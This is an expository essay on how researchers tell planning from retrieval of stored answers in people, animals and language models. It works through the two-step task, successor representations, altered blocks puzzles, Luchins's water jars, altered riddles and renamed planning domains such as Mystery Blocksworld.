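The two-step task's designers wanted to exclude a learner that stores one value for left and one for right, and in the original task the interaction does so. It doesn't exclude a learner, such as the latent-state agent, that divides the situation differently and stores an action for each part. A test excludes only the kinds of retrieval its designer thought of. A pass therefore counts against the simple habit learner, but hardly at all against the latent-state agent.

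How likely real subjects are to use such rules depends on their training. Akam and colleagues think these rules explain little of the published human work, because researchers explained the task to the participants, who then had too few trials to discover the regularity. Animals train for much longer, and so did the people in one study. After that extra practice, doing a demanding second task at the same time no longer reduced their apparent planning. Akam and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule may have replaced the planning by then.

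They also propose a harder version, in which the experimenter sometimes reverses which side usually leads to which screen. A reward at green would then no longer consistently favor one side, but a planner that keeps track of the transitions would adjust easily. A retriever would have to track both which screen is good and which side usually leads to which screen. These combine into four situations, each with one correct side, so four stored entries would still be enough. The change makes the rule much harder to learn, but not impossible.

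### Planners that look like habit learners

The test can also mistake planning for habit. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that people plan over whole sequences of actions, just as someone decides to tie a shoelace without deciding to make each loop. A participant might decide on "left, then left" before seeing which screen comes up. If she is rewarded, she learns only that the sequence worked, because the reward looks the same whichever screen she passed through. She repeats the sequence, so her first choice is left again even after a rare transition. In the standard analysis she looks like a model-free learner, though she chose the sequence for its expected result.

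Morris and Cushman showed that this confusion depends on rewards being all or nothing. They ran experiments with rewards from −5 to 5, which encourage participants to think of each pair of screen and option as a separate outcome. Participants still showed the model-free pattern for single actions, along with signs of planning over sequences. So a model-free pattern in the original task doesn't prove that someone did not plan.

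### Stored predictions

The successor representation is another way of getting flexible behavior without full planning. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. Russek and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the definition. If *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of future visits to *s′* from *s*, with later visits counting for less, then the value of *s* is

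*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*) × *R*(*s′*),

where *R*(*s′*) is the reward in state *s′* and the sum runs over all states. An agent can learn *M* from experience by much the same updating that a model-free learner uses for rewards.

In an example with six rooms, room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which holds $50. For simplicity, later visits count as much as earlier ones. The agent has stored that starting in room 1 leads to one visit to room 5 and none to room 6, and that starting in room 2 leads to one visit to room 6 and none to room 5. It therefore values room 1 at $10 and room 2 at $50, and chooses room 2.

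Now someone puts the agent in room 3, and it walks to room 5 and finds $100. The agent updates only its stored reward for room 5. When it next calculates the value of room 1, it gets $100, so it switches to room 1 without ever having gone from there to the new prize.

Suppose instead that the prizes stay the same, but the agent is put in rooms 3 and 4 and finds that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 to 5. It corrects what it has stored for those rooms, but its entry for room 1 still predicts a visit to 5 until it walks from room 1 again. So it keeps choosing room 2, which now leads to $10.

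| Learner | Chooses at first | Chooses after room 5 gets $100 | Chooses after 3 and 4 swap exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Successor representation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model-based | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers call changing the prize "reward revaluation" and changing the exits "transition revaluation". Outcome devaluation is a kind of reward revaluation, so an agent with stored predictions passes it, even when the prize is several steps from the start and the agent has never worked through those steps.

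*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used both changes to test whether people store such predictions. In the first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three images that led to different rewards, and rated which starting image they preferred. Then they saw only the later parts of the sequences, where the rewards had swapped, the links between images had swapped, or nothing had changed. Finally, they rated the starting images again.

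A model-based learner would adjust equally to a change of reward and a change of links, and a model-free learner would adjust to neither. The participants adjusted to both, but more to the change of reward. They also took longer to answer after a change of links. When nothing had changed, their ratings barely moved. Momennejad and colleagues attribute the results to a mixture of stored predictions and full planning, with planning used most where the stored predictions were out of date.

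Another explanation is that people plan, but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of such a planner. Two details of the 2017 work count against this explanation. Participants in the first experiment did not take longer to learn the new links than the new rewards. The second experiment, in which people chose their own way through a tree of rooms, made it possible to check whether links are simply harder to learn by adding a condition where only rewards change but stored predictions still fail. A large prize appears behind a door that the participant previously had no reason to choose. Her stored predictions describe where she used to go, so they leave that door out. In both experiments, people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed links. How people acquire the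 stored predictions is still unknown, according to Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*.

### The same designs with language models

The six rooms come from a prompt in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023). A cognitive map is a representation of how places or states connect, which lets an animal find a route it has never taken. The researchers turned human experiments on such maps into text and gave them to eight language models of the time, including GPT-4. Because the original experiments used images or video, they hoped the problems were not in the models' training data.

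GPT-4 scored 0.99 on routes of one step, 0.82 on two and 0.55 on three. It scored 0.67 after a change of reward, 0.60 after a change of links, and only 0.21 when a change of reward called for a new route. If GPT-4 relied on stored predictions, it should have failed in both of the last two conditions, but it did badly only in the last. The comparison is rough, though, since scores varied a good deal within each condition.

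A model could also answer correctly after each change in the published example prompts by switching rooms whenever the text reports a change. Room 2 is the right answer at first, and room 1 is the right answer both after the reward changes and after the links change. The human experiment could catch such a rule, because nothing changed in some of its games.

Momennejad and colleagues thought the models were relying on another shortcut. In the small problems, the prompt spells out every complete route, so a model can copy a route and alter one step. In larger problems, with rooms in dense clusters, the prompt gives only the individual links. The models could list those links correctly, but they also invented links, went in loops, or took needlessly long routes. Asked for the shortest path into the next cluster, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10%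 of the time at others. The researchers concluded that it had used memorized routes where it succeeded. In the small problems, the prompt itself supplied the routes, so a model could use retrieval even on a problem that appears nowhere in its training data.

These models are now three years old, so their scores are out of date. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 newer models whose internal workings can be inspected. Each problem gave two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and the model had to give a third that follows from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) answered most kinds of question reliably, and did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

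A model could answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter in two ways. It could work out Carol's place in the family while reading and look it up when asked, or it could store the two links separately and combine them when asked, which resembles planning over a model. Both methods give the same answer, so Qin and colleagues had each model read a second text, in which Beth is Alice's mother rather than her daughter and Carol is still Beth's daughter. They then copied the internal states for the last relationship from that text into the first. If those states recorded Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now answer that she is Alice's sister. If they recorded only her link to Beth, it should still answer that she is Alice's granddaughter.

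The models mostly still answered that she was the granddaughter, so they had stored links and combined them when asked. In some cases, especially with family trees, the answers shifted toward the second text, and the researchers do not know why. The problems had only two links and required the models to answer questions about relationships, not to choose actions or adjust to a change. Combining links in this way is one of the abilities that planning requires.

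## Does the plan change when the rules for the actions change?

In the experiments on stored predictions, researchers swapped the exits of two rooms, which changed where an action led but not the goal. A researcher can similarly alter one precondition or effect in a familiar planning problem so that the well-known plan becomes wrong. The original and altered problems form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in only one detail. An agent that derives its plans from the action model should give a different plan for each, while an agent that retrieves plans by resemblance will probably give the old plan for both because the problems look almost the same.

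### Altering the three-block puzzle

The three-block puzzle starts with C on A and B beside them, and the usual plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. Suppose a new rule forbids moving C. An agent working back from the goal finds that A has to move, that A must be clear first, and that only moving C would clear it, so it should conclude that there is no plan. An agent that remembers the answer should give the usual three moves, the first of which breaks the new rule.

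Kambhampati offered this version to the *New York Times* as an example of a problem that language models got wrong, although Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, could already solve it. An agent could pass this test by learning to answer "impossible" whenever a famous puzzle comes with an odd restriction. A better test changes the rules so that a different plan solves the problem. It also helps to include a restriction that doesn't affect the solution.

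| Added rule | Correct answer | Result of the usual plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may move C | No plan exists | Breaks the rule at the first move |
| C can go to the table only from on top of B | C onto B, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | Breaks the rule at the first move |
| No block may move more than once | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | Succeeds |

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, combines both kinds of alteration in one score:

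score = P(correct answer after a change that matters) − P(changed answer after a change that doesn't)

An agent that always gives the usual plan scores 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that answers "impossible" to every odd version always gets the puzzle with the immovable C right, but it also abandons a good plan whenever the added rule is irrelevant, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. Jia applied the score to choices among six actions, and in one experiment the prompt contained a code for the correct action. High scores in that experiment show only that a model follows the relevant line of its prompt, not that it can work out a plan.

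### Luchins's water jars

People often fail tests of this kind. Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments in 1942, using problems about measuring water with three jars. The rules for pouring never change, but the sizes of the jars do, and with them the method that works. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, describe three types of problem:

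- Practice problems have only a long solution. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100, one fills the second jar, then pours from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice.
- Critical problems have a long and a short solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the long method works, but so does filling the first jar and pouring 3 units out of it.
- The extinction problem has only the short solution. In an example from *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness, the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 and the goal is 6. The long method gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives 6.

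Shulman (1951) reports in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* that one group of college freshmen who had practiced the long method used it in 77% of their answers to the first two critical problems. People who had not practiced it generally used the short method.

Luchins thought that practice problems after the first made no difference. To test this, Crooks and McNeil gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems, then two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems.

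| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used short method on both late critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The groups were small, so single percentages are unreliable, but the overall decline with practice was statistically significant.

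The long method still gives the right amount of water on a critical problem, so using it is not necessarily a mistake. Shulman pointed out that a practiced person can apply it in seconds and might take longer to find the shortcut. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* calls changing to the shortcut an optional switch, as opposed to a forced switch, where the known method stops working. A minimal pair forces a switch, so the extinction problem is the closer comparison. More than half of the people with the most practice failed it, although the solution was a single subtraction.

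These people were probably still applying the stored method, so the test correctly identified how they approached that problem. It doesn't show that they were unable to work out the answer, since 95% of the people without practice did. Failing a minimal pair is stronger evidence of what an agent did on that occasion than of what it can do. Luchins also found that people kept to the long method more often when they were short of time, though time pressure doesn't change their ability to subtract.

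Some animals are better than people at switching to a shortcut when the old method still works. Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, taught 60 people, 7 rhesus macaques and 22 capuchins to select three icons in order, then gave them 96 trials on which they could go straight to the last icon. The monkeys used the shortcut, but the people didn't. This hardly shows that capuchins plan better than people. Shulman's rats behaved more like the people. After they had learned a short path to food, he used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he took the harness off, they often kept to the zigzag although the short path was open.

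### Loosening the rules for GPT-4's plans

In 2023, Kambhampati's group left the problems alone and loosened the rules for scoring the answers. The group had asked GPT-4 to solve block problems and wanted to know what was wrong with the plans that failed. It rescored them in two ways, separately and together:

- Delete relaxation ignores every action's delete list, so that once a fact is true it stays true.
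- Precondition relaxation ignores every action's preconditions, so that any action is possible at any time.

For example, the plan "C to the table, A onto B, B onto C" fails under the real rules, because A is on B when B has to move. It passes under delete relaxation, because B still counts as clear after A is placed on it. With both relaxations, a plan passes if each fact in the goal was true at the start or some action in the plan adds it. The plan "C to the table, B onto C" fails even then, because no move puts A on B.

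GPT-4 still failed many of the problems under the loosest scoring. Those plans left out part of the goal, which is a larger error than overlooking that one move blocks another. An agent that works out its plans but misses an interaction would more often produce a plan in which one move blocks another. A missing part of the goal suggests a stored plan that fits the problem badly, but an agent that lost track of a long goal would make the same error.

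### Changed assumptions and altered puzzles

Also in 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues published *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested language models on 11 familiar tasks and on versions with a changed assumption. One changed version was addition in base 9, where 46 + 35 is 82 instead of 81, because 6 + 5 makes one nine with two left over. The models, including GPT-4, had some success on the changed versions but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers used separate questions to check whether a model understood the changed assumption.

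Later researchers altered famous puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses 97 well-known logic puzzles and a similarly worded version of each with the difficulty removed. All the models did much better on the originals than on the easier versions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues kept the difficulty. They tested eleven models on 25 puzzles and 149 variations that had different details and solutions but required the same kind of reasoning. The models were almost perfect on the originals but significantly worse than people on the variations. They often gave the solution to the original, with a confident explanation that no longer fitted.

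If a change removes a puzzle's difficulty, solving it no longer takes a plan, so a correct answer shows only that the model read the new version and did not repeat the old answer. Solving a variation that still requires several steps of reasoning is better evidence of inference.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with people. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

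| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best conventional planner in Corrêa et al.'s comparison, had the smallest drop and rarely treated a riddle as having a trick when it had none. Each of the other models made that mistake on more than a third of the altered riddles.

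Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorization directly. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better the models had memorized a riddle, the more accurate they were on it and the less accurate they were on its altered version. This would be expected if the models were recalling answers, because the stored answer helps on the original riddle and hurts on the altered one.

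The comparison with people is less informative. Only 8 of the 600 human answers came from someone who already knew the riddle, and the researchers excluded those. The people had no remembered answer to mislead them, like Crooks and McNeil's group with no practice problems, while the models were like the group with forty. A fairer experiment would teach people the original riddles first.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tried to give language models the kind of practice that Luchins gave people, by putting worked examples before math problems for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The examples improved the models' scores but didn't change how many steps they took. The researchers interpreted the models' need for several steps as a mental set, Luchins's term for the habit. But Luchins's evidence was that practice made people choose a longer method than they otherwise would.

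### Misreadings and prompts

If someone says that a cowboy came on Sunday and left on Monday, then asks "how is this possible?", a listener may well think the speaker has muddled a riddle, and so answer the intended one, because the question makes little sense otherwise. A model could make the same assumption, and then its answer reflects a judgment about the speaker more than a failure to reason. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defense, that a model is statistically justified in expecting a trick because text that looks like a riddle nearly always has one. They reply that the models still did not check whether this question needed a trick.

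*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) has an example in which a reasoning model did notice the change. Fibonacci's puzzle is to find how many pairs of rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. The reasoning model called the literal meaning trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and applied the usual growth pattern. Simple recall does not describe this well, because the model read the new condition and explained it away, but the familiar puzzle still determined how it interpreted the words.

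A researcher can guard against such misreadings by telling the model that the change is deliberate, or by checking separately whether the model understands it, as Wu and colleagues did. It also helps to choose a change that nobody would make by accident. For example, "nobody may move C" resembles nothing in the ordinary three-block puzzle, whereas "Sunday" could easily be a slip for "Monday".

Prompting is another way to find out whether an agent could have worked out the answer. Luchins warned some people in his experiments not to be blind, and more than half of them then found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a short popular account. But in a 1950 abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and his wife Edith write that their attempts to prevent or weaken the habit had mostly been ineffective, and that even giving people real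 jars and liquid did little.

If a short prompt restores a model's performance, its failure without the prompt shows only what it does by default. But some prompts reveal part of the answer. Telling the model that the puzzle differs from the famous version reveals that the remembered answer is wrong, which is most of the solution if the change removed the puzzle's difficulty. Asking it to list what each move requires before choosing one reveals nothing about the answer, so an improvement after that prompt is better evidence that the model can do means-end inference.

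Letting a model reason at length before it answers may have a similar effect, but the evidence is mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares well-known probability puzzles with disguised versions, on which average performance fell by more than 20%. The worst-performing models didn't write out their reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models without extended reasoning, so the reported scores may understate what the models can do. But in the rabbit example, extended reasoning caused the model's mistake.

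### How much a familiar wrong answer reveals

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle is more informative if it is the right answer to the original. Suppose that an agent that infers gets the altered puzzle right 90% of the time, gives the familiar answer 2% of the time and makes some other error 8% of the time. Suppose the figures for an agent that retrieves are 5%, 85% and 10%. Starting from even odds:

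| Answer | Inferrer gives it | Retriever gives it | P(inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Familiar but wrong | 2% | 85% | 2% |
| Wrong in another way | 8% | 10% | 44% |

If a model gives the original answer after the rules change, it almost certainly did not infer its plan on that occasion, while any other error is very weak evidence. A test that records only right and wrong can't separate these two kinds of error. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* counts wrong solutions that nearly copy the original solution separately from other wrong ones. Fascendini and colleagues used a looser category. They found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick, but a model can look for a trick without giving the original answer.

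The 2% in the table is the figure most open to dispute. If the inferring agent assumes the changed rule is a mistake one time in five, it gives the familiar answer about 22% of the time, and the probability of inference after a familiar answer rises from 2% to 20%. An agent can also overlook the new rule and reason correctly from the old ones, which in the three-block puzzle gives the same plan as retrieval.

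A researcher can separate oversight from recall by making the same kind of change to an obscure puzzle of equal difficulty. A merely careless agent should overlook the new rule about as often in both puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes a second set of the easy versions, with the same logic but a new setting and wording, which allows a similar comparison. If a model does better on the second set, the famous wording was probably drawing it toward the old answer. Rewording doesn't always prevent recall, since some of the stronger models in the probability study recognized the original puzzle anyway.

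How much an error reveals also depends on the number of possible answers. That study includes an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, a host who knows where the prize is opens another door without it, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, which would be true, for example, if the host opened a door only when the first pick was right. There are only two answers, so every error is the familiar answer, and an agent that guesses at random will give it half the time.

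In other puzzles, an agent may tend to reach the familiar answer without having memorized it. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested this by removing clues from published puzzles with a single solution, so that other solutions became valid as well. A model that remembered the published solution should have favored it. Three openly available models, the largest of them gpt-oss-20b, gave it at a rate within 0.6 percentage points of what a mixture of search procedures predicted, although the margin of error was about six points.

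The models had favorite solutions, and two models favored the same one in 119 of 144 comparisons. But the published solution was the shared favorite in only 33% of those agreements, compared with 42% if each model had chosen at random. So models can converge on an answer without having memorized it, because they search in a similar order. Nobody knows whether these three had seen the puzzles in training, so the result does not conflict with the evidence on riddles, where the models had demonstrably memorized some of the text.

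## What does performance on renamed planning problems show?

Renaming changes the words of a planning problem but keeps every rule, whereas a minimal pair changes a rule and keeps the familiar words. Researchers rename a problem by replacing the names of its actions, objects and predicates (terms for facts, such as "on" and "clear") with arbitrary ones, which is called obfuscation. An agent that finds its plans by matching words should then find none, while an agent that derives them from preconditions and effects still has all the information it needs.

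### The three-block puzzle in disguise

The best-known disguised problem set is Mystery Blocksworld. It is based on a version of the block problems in which a hand lifts and places one block at a time, so there are four actions instead of one. The new names are English words unrelated to blocks.

| Ordinary name | Disguised name |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | Attack |
| Put a block down on the table | Succumb |
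| Unstack a block from another block | Feast |
| Stack a block on another block | Overcome |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

In the disguised three-block puzzle, C craves A, the facts "planet A", "planet B", "province B" and "province C" hold, and there is harmony. The goal is that A craves B and B craves C. The plan is:

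1. Feast C from A.
2. Succumb C.
3. Attack B.
4. Overcome B from C.
5. Attack A.
6. Overcome A from B.

These are the usual three moves, each split into lifting a block and placing it.

A conventional planner uses names only to check whether two facts or objects are the same. Suppose we rename everything in a problem, giving different things different names. An action's preconditions hold in a state exactly when the renamed action's preconditions hold in the renamed state, and the renamed action adds and deletes the corresponding renamed facts. So every plan for the original problem corresponds to a plan of the same length for the renamed one, and the planner searches through the same possibilities.

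### From GPT-4 to o1

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning problems for testing language models. It includes versions of its domains disguised with misleading words or random strings of letters and digits. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the idea to the planning researcher Drew McDermott, whose Mystery domain hid a planning problem behind unrelated names.

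Kambhampati's group has tested new models mostly on 600 block problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. The results below come from the later version of that work by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) and from the group's first study of o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The models saw no worked example.

| System | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
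|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward (conventional planner) | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Among models without extended reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on the ordinary problems. GPT-4 improved a little with help, solving 26 problems with misleading words when the prompt included a worked example and 54 when the example also spelled out the state before and after each action. GPT-4's low scores were Kambhampati's main evidence for approximate retrieval.

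Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter rated the Mystery problems as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain", so the model refused to answer them. This failure had nothing to do with planning, and renaming with random strings avoids it.

o1-preview, an early release of o1, was the first model to make real progress on the disguised problems. The group added the version with random strings because Mystery Blocksworld had been public for two years and might have been in the model's training data. o1-preview solved fewer of these problems, but the researchers had also changed the format of the prompt, so prior exposure is only one possible reason for the difference.

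For one Mystery problem, o1-preview's answer listed the facts each action required and the earlier step that made each one true. An agent that works out a plan has to find these connections, although a model could also write them down after recalling the plan.

### Eight domains with random names

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. Their block problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Miconic, in which an elevator delivers passengers, and Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid. The prompt contained the rules, the problem, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt at each of the 360 problems. The models then attempted the same problems with the names replaced by random strings.

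| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed problems, while GPT-5, released less than four months later, solved 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three problems of the best conventional planner, though it generated many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems than on the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer ordinary problems than GPT-5 but lost a smaller share of them when the problems were renamed, so dependence on names doesn't simply follow from weakness at planning.

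The comparison ends with models from early 2026, and later work on renamed problems has mostly used older or smaller ones. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 block problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names each time. It solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The rise at the end is a difference of one problem and means nothing, but the overall decline is probably real.

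### Recognizing a domain without its names

Corrêa and colleagues also read the reasoning text that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced for the renamed problems. The model often identified the original domain. For example, it recognized Sokoban from the structure of a grid with boxes to push, although every name was a random string. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile (robots painting floor tiles), Sokoban and Transport (vehicles delivering packages), but never Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), Miconic, Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples) or Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts).

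A model that has identified a domain can recall what it has learned about it, so renaming no longer prevents retrieval. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score depended on this, it should have lost many more problems in the domains that it didn't identify. Adding up the scores by domain gives these totals, with ordinary names first and random strings second:

| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
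|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognized, a loss of 7% of its score there, and seven fewer in the others, a loss of 5%. It therefore did not need to identify the domain to succeed. The two losses are equal partly by luck, because the model lost seven problems in Floortile but gained four in Transport. Renaming is unlikely to have made Transport easier, and the model attempted each problem only once, so a difference of a few problems in a domain may be chance.

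It is also uncertain whether the model failed to recognize the other four domains. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The model may have recognized a domain without the summary mentioning it.

A model can also follow a familiar pattern without knowing which domain it belongs to. In Miconic, for example, a planner can simply fetch the passengers one at a time and take each to the right floor. If a model recognizes that one action picks something up, another moves it and a third drops it, the model can apply the routine it would use for parcels. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. The models have probably encountered the structure of all eight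 competition domains before.

GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized and 17% in the other four, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Corrêa and colleagues don't report whether these two models recognized any domains. One possible explanation is that models have stored the most material under the names of well-known domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, so a model that doesn't recognize the renamed versions loses the most there. But these domains are also largely about space, so removing words like "on" and "left" would also hurt a model that was working out what its actions do.

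### Why an agent might need the names

If performance drops after renaming, the agent may have been using the original names to retrieve plans, or it may have been using information in those names to infer plans.

Models trained on a narrow set of examples give some idea of what retrieval by name looks like. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained on planning problems that included ordinary Blocksworld. It produced no valid plans for the disguised version, and tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original actions, such as stacking and unstacking. As with the altered riddles, giving a familiar wrong answer is good evidence of retrieval.

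Changing the names during training can also hurt performance. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained one copy of a small model on problems whose names increasingly changed from one problem to the next, so that it could not learn to associate a name with a use. That copy produced significantly fewer valid plans than the copy trained with ordinary names.

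But names can also help an agent that infers. Someone who reads that C is on A knows that C can't also be on B and that taking A away would leave C without support, while someone who reads that C craves A has to work out any such limits from the rules. Random strings are also long and easy to miscopy. Debnath and colleagues attribute Qwen's whole decline to malformed actions and actions with unmet preconditions. A malformed action may be only a copying error, but an unmet precondition suggests that the model lost track of the state.

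Small errors of this kind can greatly lower scores on long plans. Suppose a plan has 50 actions and an agent gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 99%, the agent completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its plans. If renaming lowers it to 98%, the agent completes about 36%. The score falls by 40%, about as much as DeepSeek-R1's.

GPT-4's drop is harder to explain this way because its problems were short. If it got each action right 88% of the time, it would solve 36% of problems that take eight actions, which is close to its score on the ordinary problems. For its success rate to fall to one problem in 600, renaming would have to lower the chance of getting each action right to about 45%.

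Kambhampati's group also tested whether GPT-4 did worse on the Mystery problems only because it lacked the information in the ordinary names. They added a translation to the prompt, explaining that "province" means the block is clear, "attack" means picking it up, and so on. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with 35% under the ordinary names. The extra work of translating the problem and then the plan may explain some of this gap, since GPT-4 was not trained to reason at length before answering. But if GPT-4 had needed the names only for their information, the translation should have recovered more of its score. Retrieval is therefore the more likely explanation for GPT-4. The same argument doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score fell very little on the renamed problems.

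### Human reasoning without familiar content

Human reasoning also depends on content. In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right.

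Most people succeed when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the participant has to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same as in the version with letters and numbers, so a person who fails that version may still be able to reason about the rule in a familiar setting.

This makes it unreasonable to require an agent that infers to do equally well without the names. But it doesn't show that the names help inference, because psychologists disagree about why the drinking version is easier. Some think people have general ways of reasoning about permission. Others think people remember cases of someone breaking the rule, which would make their success partly retrieval.

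Kambhampati's group tested people only on ordinary block problems, on which people did much better than the language models. Having people solve renamed problems too would allow a direct comparison of how renaming affects people and models. If people also lost about a quarter of their score after renaming, as GPT-5 did, a loss of that size would be weak evidence of retrieval.

Meaningful names don't always help models solve planning problems. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a program for a whole domain instead of a plan for one problem. Some programs guided a search by estimating how far a state was from the goal, and others chose the next action directly. The researchers replaced facts such as "(at dog kitchen)" with strings such as "(p2 o1 o3)". After this change, the programs that guided a search solved at least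 three more problems in three of the ten domains and at least three fewer in two. The programs that chose actions directly did better in one domain and worse in two.

The method is more forgiving than asking for a plan, because each model wrote ten programs of each kind and the researchers kept the best one for each domain. Chen and colleagues say that more experiments are needed. Still, the models wrote action-choosing programs that solved every test problem in three domains that had no meaningful names. The models may have recognized those domains by their structure, but they can't have relied on the words.

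### Retrieval by structure

A high score on renamed problems rules out retrieval that depends on words, but not retrieval in which an agent recognizes the pattern of preconditions and effects and applies a procedure it already has for that pattern. The three-block template in the first section would still work after any renaming if the agent filled the template's slots according to the roles that objects play in the rules.

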